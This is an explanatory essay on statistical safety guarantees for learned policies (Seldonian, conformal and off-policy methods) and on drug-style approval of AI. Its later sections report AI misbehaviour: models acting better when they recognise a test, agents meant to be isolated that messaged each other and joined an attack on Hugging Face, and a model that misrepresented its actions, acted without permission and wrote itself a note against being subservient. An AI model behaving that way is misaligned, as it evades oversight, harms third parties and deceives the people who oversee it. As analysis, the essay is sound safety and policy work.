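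> With your present insulin settings, your blood sugar is low (70 or below) for about 15 minutes a day on average. This program uses your own records to look for better settings, and it suggests them only if it finds good evidence that they will not increase that average. Otherwise, you keep your present settings. The program can make mistakes. If 100 people each used it once, we would expect at most about 5 to get new settings that increased their average time with low blood sugar. This applies only while your meals, health and routine stay much as they were in your records. You may still have low blood sugar on any given day.

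The harm is now measured in minutes and the failures are counted in people, so a reader is less likely to confuse them. The comparison with the present settings comes first because the guarantee does not ensure any particular level of safety. The word "about" is necessary before the 5 because the algorithm relies on an approximate statistical test.

Time at or below 70 is easier for patients to understand, but the version of the algorithm that limited it needed more data before it could suggest new settings. Thomas and colleagues think this is because the original measure also counted milder dips, so each day's data gave the algorithm more to learn from. A designer may have to choose between a measure that patients understand and one that lets the algorithm help them sooner.

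The wording above is also untested, and some readers would probably still think that 5 people in 100 get low blood sugar. A designer could test it the way Holst and colleagues tested their summaries, by giving different versions to different people and asking what the 5 refers to. If most people got it wrong, the designer could give the number to the doctor who chooses δ and a shorter version to the patient. The shorter version should still include "It can make mistakes", because without it the patient would read the same promise as in the press release.

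## Which trial methods carry over to learned policies

A developer who wants to make a claim like the one about insulin settings must first decide what to limit, such as average harm, harm on the worst days or harm to a particular group of users. Trialists and regulators face the same choice with drugs, and most of their methods have a counterpart for policies that an algorithm has learned from data. These counterparts average over different things, so some are much more informative than others for a person who is about to rely on the policy once.

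### Testing on data that did not choose the policy

Researchers running a drug trial write down the main outcome, the number of patients and the statistical test before they see any results. If they chose afterwards, they could search through many outcomes for one that looked good by luck. With a learned policy, the search happens during training, when an algorithm may compare thousands of versions. Developers get similar protection by testing the chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it, as Seldonian algorithms do.

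Suppose a developer has 20 policies that each harm 10% of users, and tries each on 200 people. The observed rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 6% on average. A developer who picks that policy and reports 6% understates the harm, although the same estimate would have been unbiased for any policy named in advance. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that selection alone is enough to cause it. If the developer tried the chosen policy on another 200 people, it would harm about 10% of them on average.

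Held-out data give an unbiased test only the first time they are used. If the policy fails and the developer retrains it and tests it again on the same data, the developer is using those data to choose the policy. Collecting new data for each attempt removes that bias, but every attempt is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass. With a 5% error rate per test, a developer who makes ten attempts with policies just over the limit will get at least one through about 40% of the time. The same problem affects a Seldonian algorithm if the user keeps rerunning it after "No Solution Found", because δ applies only to a single run.

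### From an observed rate to a limit

An unbiased estimate can still be too low by luck, so the developer needs a margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for *n* independent test uses:

upper limit = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With 1,000 uses and δ at 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/2,000) = 0.0387, or 3.9 percentage points. To certify with 95% confidence that the policy causes harm in at most 10% of uses, the developer needs an observed rate of at most about 6.1%, or 61 harms. A developer who plans up to ten attempts could divide the 5% among them, as the insulin experiment did with its 27 candidates. If the ten shares were equal, each test would allow only 48 harms.

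Hoeffding's inequality works for any measure of harm with known limits, so its margin is wide. When each use either causes harm or doesn't, an exact calculation would allow 84 harms in 1,000 instead of 61. The difference is much larger for rare harms. To certify a harm rate of at most 1% if no harm occurs, a developer needs 299 uses with the engineers' zero-failure formula but about 15,000 with Hoeffding's inequality.

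The limit applies to the average risk over all the uses that the test represents. Someone who is about to use the policy once and knows of nothing unusual about their case can reasonably take the observed 6% as their own risk and allow that it could be as high as 10%. If they know of a difference, such as a kidney disease that few of the test users had, their risk may not be close to either figure.

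### A safety test for chatbots

A recent method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots, is also based on data splitting and a limit on the mean. Many developers train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a second model to score responses as those people would, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

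In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier, Thomas and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a cost model to score how harmful it is. They aim to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

Their algorithm follows the usual Seldonian steps. It trains a candidate on some of its prompts under a stricter limit than the real one, because a candidate that barely met the real limit in training would often fail the safety test. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost of the candidate's responses to the remaining prompts. If the candidate fails, the developers can keep the model they started with.

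Chittepu and colleagues ran this 30 times on a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 resampled training examples each time and setting δ to 0.1. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed by δ. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches an unsafe model.

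A second experiment used a larger model, with 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. The researchers compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also limits average cost but has no safety test. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met all but the two strictest. With only one run at each limit, this is weak evidence about how often either method fails.

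The guarantee is also less directly tied to real harm than a limit on low blood sugar is. The cost model learns from people's judgments of which of two responses is more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would leave these comparisons unchanged, so they cannot determine the score at which a response becomes harmful. Safe RLHF sets that threshold at zero by adding training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out but still used zero as the limit in their main tests. A model can therefore meet the limit without being safe in any sense that people have checked.

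Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the limit would apply only to their average. If 98 of 100 responses score −5 and the other two score +100, the average is −2.9 and the model passes. In the researchers' own comparisons, the cost model classified about 1 to 3% of responses from models trained with the new method as harmful. Someone asking one question can conclude that responses to questions like those in the test have a low average cost, but not that the response they receive is harmless.

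The proof assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve, which is reasonable with 4,000 samples. It also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may reword their requests to get around the model's safeguards.

### Limits on the worst days

A policy can meet a limit on the average and still allow some very bad days. Suppose someone's blood sugar is low for 15 minutes a day on average. That could mean 15 minutes every day, or 150 minutes on one day in ten and none on the others. Both the average over the worst tenth of days and the 95th percentile (the level that 95% of days do not exceed) distinguish these cases, since each is 15 minutes in the first and 150 in the second.

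If the developer can run the new policy, the tolerance bounds used for injectors also apply. But a bound that covers 99% of days with 95% confidence requires 299 days of testing, which is too long to try an unproven insulin policy on a patient. Off-policy evaluation avoids this testing by using records from the old policy to predict how the new one would perform.

The method gives each record a weight, which is the chance that the new policy would have made the recorded choices divided by the chance that the old policy would. Suppose the old policy picks a low dose on 80% of days and a high dose on 20%, while the new one would pick them on 40% and 60%. A low-dose day gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a high-dose day gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. If 4 of 80 low-dose days and 6 of 20 high-dose days included low blood sugar, the estimated rate under the new policy is

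(4 × 0.5 + 6 × 3) / 100 = 20%,

compared with 10% under the old one.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extended this method from averages to the whole distribution of outcomes. If *G*ᵢ is the total score of record *i* and ρᵢ is its weight, they estimate the share of outcomes at or below any level *v* as

*F*(*v*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of ρᵢ over all records with *G*ᵢ ≤ *v*.

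They put confidence intervals around this share at several levels of *v*, dividing δ among the intervals. The share never falls as *v* rises, so the intervals also limit it between those levels. Together, the intervals form a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The band then gives a limit on the average, on any percentile or on the average of the worst cases.

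All these limits hold at once because they come from one band. A user can therefore decide which measure matters after seeing the results, but a trialist with a single prespecified test cannot. The user must still choose the policy using other data, since the band is valid for one policy, not for whichever of 20 looks best on the same data.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on several simulated tasks, including treating type 1 diabetes. As they expected, limits on the worst outcomes needed more data than limits on the median. Their plots of whole distributions used about 95,000 records. If each record covered one day, as in the 2019 insulin experiment, one patient would need about 260 years to supply that many.

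The method requires the developer to know how likely the old policy was to make each recorded choice, and the old policy must have had a reasonable chance of making every choice the new one might make. It also works badly when a record contains many decisions, because the weights multiply. In the dosing example, ten high-dose choices in a row would give a record a weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and a few such records could determine the whole estimate.

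A limit on the worst days can help a patient prepare. If at least 95% of days will have no more than 40 minutes of low blood sugar, the patient knows that up to one day in 20 could be worse, but not which days those will be.

### Separate limits for named groups

Doctors could give natalizumab patients a more useful figure than the average once they had separate rates for people with and without antibodies. Developers can similarly set a limit for each group of users. Thomas and colleagues' framework accepts any number of limits, each with its own δ. One of their algorithms lets a user enter a limit based on a group's error rates, such as how often the algorithm wrongly predicts a low grade for women.

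They tested this on the Brazilian student records with five definitions of fairness. Their algorithm reliably enforced all five, while two existing fairness algorithms each violated at least one. But limiting the difference between two groups doesn't limit the harm to each. A policy that harms 30% of men and 30% of women has no difference between them, so a developer who wants to protect both groups has to limit the rate in each.

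Setting a separate limit for each group takes much more data. In the earlier example, 1,000 uses gave a margin of 3.9 points. If the developer divides those uses equally between ten groups, each group has 100 uses and a margin of more than 12 points, so even a group with no harms could not meet a limit of 10%. To get a 3.9-point margin for every group, with 95% confidence that all ten limits are correct, the developer needs 1,769 uses per group, or about 17,700 in all.

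Small groups make this harder still. If a group makes up 5% of users and the developer recruits at random, it must recruit about 35,000 people to get 1,769 from the group. It can recruit fewer by going to the group directly, if it knows how to find the members.

Members of a named group can use its limit instead of the overall one, which may change the decision for someone whose group has an unusually high rate. But the limit is still an average within the group, and it does not protect people with a trait that nobody recorded, like the 1 patient in 20 in the earlier example who had all the reactions. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about harms when they say that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

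### Guarantees that also average over the data

Conformal methods offer a guarantee with one layer instead of two. Suppose a program predicts blood sugar two hours after a meal, and its developer wants to add a range that contains the true value 90% of the time. The developer compares the program's predictions with measurements in 100 calibration cases and sorts the errors by size. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in that order. It therefore has a 91/101 chance, or 90.1%, of being no larger than the 91st smallest calibration error, so the developer extends the range by the size of that error on either side of the prediction.

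This guarantee is marginal: the 90.1% is an average over both the new case and the calibration data. But the developer has only one set of calibration data. The share of new cases that the range covers varies between calibration sets of 100 cases, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and it is below 90% for about 45% of sets.

The developer could make a two-layer claim from the same data by using a larger error to set the range.

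| | Marginal guarantee | Two-layer guarantee (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Error that sets the range | 91st smallest of 100 | 96th smallest of 100 |
| Average share of new cases covered | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Calibration sets that give less than 90% coverage | 45% | 2.4% |

The marginal version gives narrower ranges but less protection against an unlucky calibration set than the two-layer version. A person relying on one prediction may reasonably treat 90% as the chance that the range is right, provided they know nothing about how the calibration turned out or how their case differs from others. But under either column of the table, a good overall figure can still hide poor results for some people, as it can with the glucose sensors.

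### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues use conformal calibration to decide how far a new policy can depart from an old one that is already safe enough. They cap the new policy's chance of choosing any action at β times the old policy's chance, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. As β increases, the resulting policy goes from almost matching the old policy to being the new policy unchanged.

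Suppose the old policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the new one would choose A 20% of the time and B 80%. A harms 2% of people and B harms 30%. The old policy then harms 4.8% of people and the new one would harm 24.4%. With β at 0.8, the cap reduces B from 80% to 0.8 × 10% = 8% and leaves A at 20%. After rescaling, the capped policy chooses B about 29% of the time and harms 10% of people.

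In practice, nobody knows these rates of harm, so the algorithm estimates them by weighting records from earlier policies, much as in off-policy evaluation. It starts with a small β and increases it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next case turning out as badly as possible, would exceed the user's limit. This resembles dose escalation in a phase I trial, except that the algorithm tests larger values of β on existing records before anyone is exposed to them.

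If the limit is α and the largest possible loss is *B*, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced by another. With α at 10%, *B* at 1 and ε at 0.02, the expected loss is at most 11.8%. The proof also requires the starting policy to meet the limit, and Prinster and colleagues assume that the mix of situations stays the same. The exact weights in the proof are too hard to compute, so the researchers use approximations, which the theorem does not strictly cover.

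The researchers tested the method on problems such as designing sequences of symbols that imitate proteins. Without the cap, more than 80% of the sequences the policy proposed were soon unusable. The cap let them control that share, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts. A limit of 60% is reasonable when the harm is a wasted computer evaluation, but the experiment provides little evidence about the low limits that a medical use would need.

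Another experiment used a related conformal method to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The method kept the average share of false claims at or below the chosen limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. Prinster and colleagues attribute the greater caution of one alternative, Learn Then Test, to its stronger, two-layer guarantee.

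They also compare their guarantee directly with the Seldonian one and conclude that neither is always better. A Seldonian algorithm limits how often it returns a policy whose average harm is too high, while their method limits the expected harm, averaged over calibration data as well as cases. A marginal limit of 10% would still allow a policy that harmed everybody in 5% of calibration sets, if the policies from the other sets harmed about 5%. In the other direction, a Seldonian limit of 10% with 95% confidence keeps the overall chance of harm to at most

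0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%,

provided that the fallback policy also meets the limit.

A Seldonian algorithm can only certify a policy or reject it, whereas the method of Prinster and colleagues can make an unsafe policy usable by restricting it. They consider this the greatest difference between the two approaches. Similarly, a regulator can approve a drug at a lower dose instead of rejecting it.

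They acknowledge that a marginal guarantee suits decisions about a whole population and is less informative about one action in one situation. They call Seldonian guarantees "conditional", but these guarantees are conditional only on the data and still average over the cases in which the policy will act. In the example with two actions, a person who is told only that the policy meets its limit can estimate their risk at about 10%. Once they learn that the policy has chosen B for them, their risk is 30%, even though both guarantees still hold.

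### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A chatbot may answer billions of queries after its release, but developers typically test it on hundreds or thousands. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would allow three million failures in a billion queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 100,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can often calculate it without waiting for a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Engineers do much the same when they measure the force of an injector's spring instead of firing 300,000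 injectors.

The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

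Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 queries could forecast that users sending 100,000 will probably find one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

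Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three powers of ten on average.

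The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure developers. The forecasts also have no confidence level, so a developer cannot use a forecast as the upper limit in a two-layer claim.

Extending the line assumes the pattern continues far beyond the data, although only ten scores determine the line's slope. It also assumes people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. The misuse experiments covered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's responses. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick unlike anything in the test, the forecast won't account for it, just as measuring 30 intact springs wouldn't reveal a rare cracked one.

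The forecast is of little use to someone asking an ordinary question, because that question is very unlikely to be the most dangerous of 90,000 queries. If every query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, a user's chance of receiving them from one query would be negligible, but the chance that a million queries would produce them at least once would be 63%. The people at risk from this kind of harm may never have used the chatbot, and their risk depends on the total number of queries.

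## Where AI systems differ from drugs, and the case for drug-style approval

Regulators can learn a lot about a drug's future patients from a trial of a few thousand people, because one patient's reaction rarely causes another's, the tablets on sale match those in the trial, and a tablet works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. These conditions hold less well for AI systems, so a guarantee based on testing them is weaker. The differences also matter politically, because in 2026 several prominent AI researchers and executives called for outside approval of powerful models before release.

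### When every copy fails together

Suppose a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000 and a million people take it. If the harms are independent, the drug will harm about 100 people, give or take 10. Now suppose a million people use copies of one learned policy, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden fault makes every copy harm its user. The expected number of people harmed is again 100, but the actual number will almost certainly be zero, and otherwise it will be a million.

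Suppose a million people use a product. Each user's risk is 1 in 10,000 whether the product injures 100 of them or has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring all of them at once, so someone deciding whether to use it has no reason to prefer one case to the other. A government has reason to prefer the first, because hospitals can treat 100 injured people but not a million at once.

Shared causes also make tests less informative. If the fault depends on the date, 1,000 tests on the same day amount to a single test for it. When results are only partly related, statisticians calculate an effective number of tests,

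*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two results. With 1,000 tests and a correlation of just 0.01, the effective number is 91.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the agents were communicating, it would have been a serious mistake to count them as 1,200 independent tests.

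A single fault can harm many patients at once with drugs too. In 2008 the FDA linked contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner, to severe reactions and deaths. Drug companies guard against this by testing batches, and AI developers can release a policy in stages. If 10,000 people get the policy first and a fault shows immediately, it harms at most 10,000 people instead of a million. Developers can also repair every copy they control at once, which no drug company can do for tablets already in people's homes. But a staged release doesn't protect against a fault that stays dormant until everyone has the policy.

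### A product that keeps changing

Doctors could build up detailed risk figures for natalizumab because the drug stayed the same for years, but developers often replace an AI model within months. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI* that other companies can change a model's risks by training it further or connecting it to other software. Regulators then have to decide which changes create a new product and whether reports of harm from one version apply to the next.

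The FDA has partly addressed the problem of changes after approval for medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

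The maker of software that detects pneumonia on X-rays, for example, could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might allow a new version only if it found at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms. The maker could not use the plan to make the software detect tumours too, because that would be a new use.

This approach would suit an insulin policy, since its developer can specify the changes and the measure of harm in advance, though each update would still need new test data. A general-purpose model is harder to cover, because a new version may have abilities that nobody planned. A regulator could allow small updates under a plan and require a full review of large ones, but would have to define "large". Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem with proposals to ban AI systems from improving themselves,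 asking whether such a ban would cover a developer who uses a coding agent to improve a training process.

### Users who look for failures

Drug companies can prepare for the older and sicker patients who will take a drug after approval by recruiting similar patients for trials, as the makers of diabetes drugs had to do. An AI system's users also change after release, and some of them will try to make it fail.

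Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. After its release, 1 request in 1,000 comes from someone trying to defeat its safeguards, and 20% of those attempts succeed. The overall failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000, three times the rate in a test with only ordinary requests. Two-thirds of the failures involve people who were seeking dangerous instructions and are more likely to use them.

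Developers look for such weaknesses through red teaming, in which testers attack the system. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests, which examine how financial institutions would cope with a crisis. Both methods tend to cover scenarios that people have already imagined. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulators have some experience with deliberate misuse. People crush slow-release opioid tablets to get the whole dose at once, so the FDA asks companies that claim a tablet resists abuse to try crushing and dissolving it. The companies also study how much recreational drug users like the altered drug. Misuse of AI can spread faster, because someone who finds a phrase that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can publish it, and anyone with access to the chatbot can use it the same day. The developer can block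 the phrase just as quickly, but only after learning about it.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes act differently because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models were less likely to act deceptively when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found the same year that suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising tests made one model misbehave somewhat more often.

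These results show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but not how large the difference is in ordinary use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that by late 2026 industry employees were warning, based on informed opinion rather than measurement, that the newest models were developing the ability to "trick" the people overseeing them.

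A model's ability to recognise tests could make a safety certificate misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses, recognises 90% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. It will misbehave in about 0.5% of tests. If it fails 50 of 10,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its misbehaviour rate would be about 0.63%, roughly an eighth of the true rate in real use. More tests would only bring the bound closer to 0.5%.

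Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, since patients may take their tablets more reliably when investigators count them. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel, since they detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A reader who made this comparison in a comment on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* argued that AI tests would have to be secret and keep changing, but that people might then see them as unaccountable.

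Keeping test questions secret conflicts with drug trial practice, in which investigators commit to a plan in advance so that others can check they followed it. A regulator could reduce the conflict by publishing the measure of harm, the number of tests and the pass mark in advance, and the questions afterwards. Developers can also make tests more like real use, monitor the model after release and study its internal workings. Carpenter and Ezell recommend combining several kinds of test, though they note that researchers have mostly studied internal workings in small models.

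### Harm to people who never used the system

Patients accept a drug's risks in the hope of benefiting from it, but an AI system may benefit one person and harm another. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes a system's "users", such as an employer that screens job applications with software, from its "subjects", such as the applicants. Measured harm to users could be zero even if the software wrongly rejected thousands of applicants.

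Some people at risk have no connection with the system, such as the victims of a weapon that a chatbot helped someone build. A pre-release test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

Drugs can also harm people who never took them. Antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which then infect others, and thalidomide injured unborn children. Approval can therefore work when third parties are at risk, as long as the regulator counts the harm to them. That harm is much harder to count when it would come from a catastrophe that has never happened.

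*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that recent incident reports from leading AI companies showed no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. By the zero-failure formula, four years without such an event give a 95% upper bound of 53% on the chance of one each year. This record provides almost no useful limit on the risk of future catastrophes, and even the 53% bound assumes that the risk stays constant while the systems become more capable.

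Withdrawing an AI model may not work either. The maker of natalizumab could stop supplying it, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But if someone has stolen or published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased drug usually endangers nobody, while an unreleased AI model can still be stolen. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some activities before release, such as a large training run.

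### Approving applications or general models

Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator can refuse, and the tests let the regulator make an informed decision. Drug companies also want to keep the regulator's trust because they will need approval for future products.

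For drug-style approval to work, the regulator must know what the product is, who makes it, which harms to look for and how to measure them. It must also notice when a company skips a test or sells an unapproved product. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage, for example, and a company would struggle to sell a new drug secretly because insurers pay only for listed ones.

Carpenter and Ezell think that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, meets these conditions poorly, mainly because regulators would find it hard to enforce rules on testing and development and because there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement is a problem even for drugs. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

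Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are necessarily permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres could help regulators detect it, and the high cost may leave only a few companies to supervise. Drug regulation also developed in stages. In 1906 the US government could act against a drug only after it was on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports and learn what to test for. They acknowledge that, with this approach, the first severe failure may be hard to recover from.

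AI Now Institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but thinks the FDA's methods suit specific applications better than general models. An insulin-dosing policy has a defined purpose and known harms, so investigators can compare it with existing treatment, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance. For general models, AI Now Institute suggests looking to financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system. It also proposes requiring developers to document their general models so that regulators can assess the applications built on them.

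This division makes sense for harms that arise in a particular use, such as a wrong insulin dose. It works less well when someone asks a general chatbot for help with a weapon, because there is no separate application to approve.

*Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, makes a stronger case for requiring approval of general models. It bases its proposal on how the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. It argues that developers should have to prove that a model is safe, since they know most about it, and that regulators should have access during development as well as to the finished product. This approach deals better with harms that come directly from the general model, but the measurements needed to prove safety are still missing. Without knowing what would count as proof, a regulator would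 have to refuse every model or rely on its own judgment.

### The proposals of 2026

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style system for AI. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he wants companies to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. He said that drug companies do about $1 billion worth of work to satisfy the FDA, and that a similar process was "the very least we should have for AI". He left the details open, but Financial Express suggests that companies might have to test how well a system follows instructions and how it behaves in dangerous situations.

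Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, but independent experts would have a majority on its board. Companies would at first submit frontier models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* adds that the body would check models for deceptive behaviour and attempts to bypass safety measures.

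Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block models. In June, he compared AI with "cars, airplanes, or drugs" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (reported in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, external evaluators within companies and limits on using AI to build its successors.

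The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress is much narrower than drug approval. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

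The proposals differ most in how they treat inconclusive evidence. The FDA does not approve a drug whose safety is in doubt, because the company has to show that the drug is safe. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to show that a model is unsafe, so a model whose safety is in doubt could still go on sale.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | If the evidence is inconclusive | Status in early December 2026 |
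|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's call | A federal regulator | No release | Public statement |
| Hassabis's standards body | At first, only the developer; later, the body | Developer decides at first; later, no release | Proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Release goes ahead | Draft shared with Congress |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | No release of the advanced models it covers | In committee |
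| White House accord | The developer | Developer decides | Voluntary agreement |

The fourth proposal, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal approval for high-risk systems as part of a licensing scheme for AI companies, but she has not introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

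Congress had enacted none of these by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a House bill on frontier AI that its sponsor was still rewriting. President Trump signed a law on 3 December, but it concerns building permits and the electricity supply of data centres (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*).

Some states have gone further than Congress, but not as far as drug-style approval. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*.

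### Speed, cost and competition

Critics say drug-style approval would slow AI development and protect the largest companies. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to "technological stagnation".

A review of an AI model can be shorter than a drug trial because developers can run thousands of tests in parallel, while investigators need a full year to observe a drug's effects over a year. Hassabis's 30-day review could be long enough to find harms that appear immediately, but not those that develop over months of use, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

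The effect of a delay also depends on whether developers can use a model to build the next one while it is under review. If they can, a 30-day review keeps users 30 days behind, but the delay does not grow. Otherwise, each review adds to the delay. If each model takes six months to build and depends on the one before, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to nine months, and two years would produce fewer than three new models instead of four. Common Dreams reports that Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a model to build the next one. He intends the wait to slow development, so the objection to this delay is partly about whether slower development is desirable.

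A high fixed cost would burden smaller companies most. The framework behind Anthropic's bill covers developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. If approval cost as much as Hinton's figure for a drug, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend two years' revenue on approval for a single model. AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's requirements reduce competition between drug companies. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which would help them until they built a frontier model. Competition also conflicts with oversight, since Carpenter and Ezell expect approval to work better with few companies.

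The FDA charges drug companies fees, and the AI Now Institute warns that this gives the companies influence over the agency. Hassabis's standards body would have the same weakness, although its independent majority might reduce it.

Foreign developers could also gain an advantage if only American companies needed approval. Access to the American market would give them a reason to seek approval too, as it does for foreign drug companies, though ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why they would submit to an American body. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe, which once had looser drug rules, moved towards American standards rather than the reverse. Restricting market access gives regulators less control over models whose weights anyone can download from abroad.

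### When the maker judges the test

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Entrepreneur reports that tests had found the model deceptive and prone to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI had earlier reported that the model was more likely than previous products to misrepresent its actions, and that it sometimes acted without asking permission. During training it had sometimes added unapproved instructions to notes summarising its work, including one that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient".

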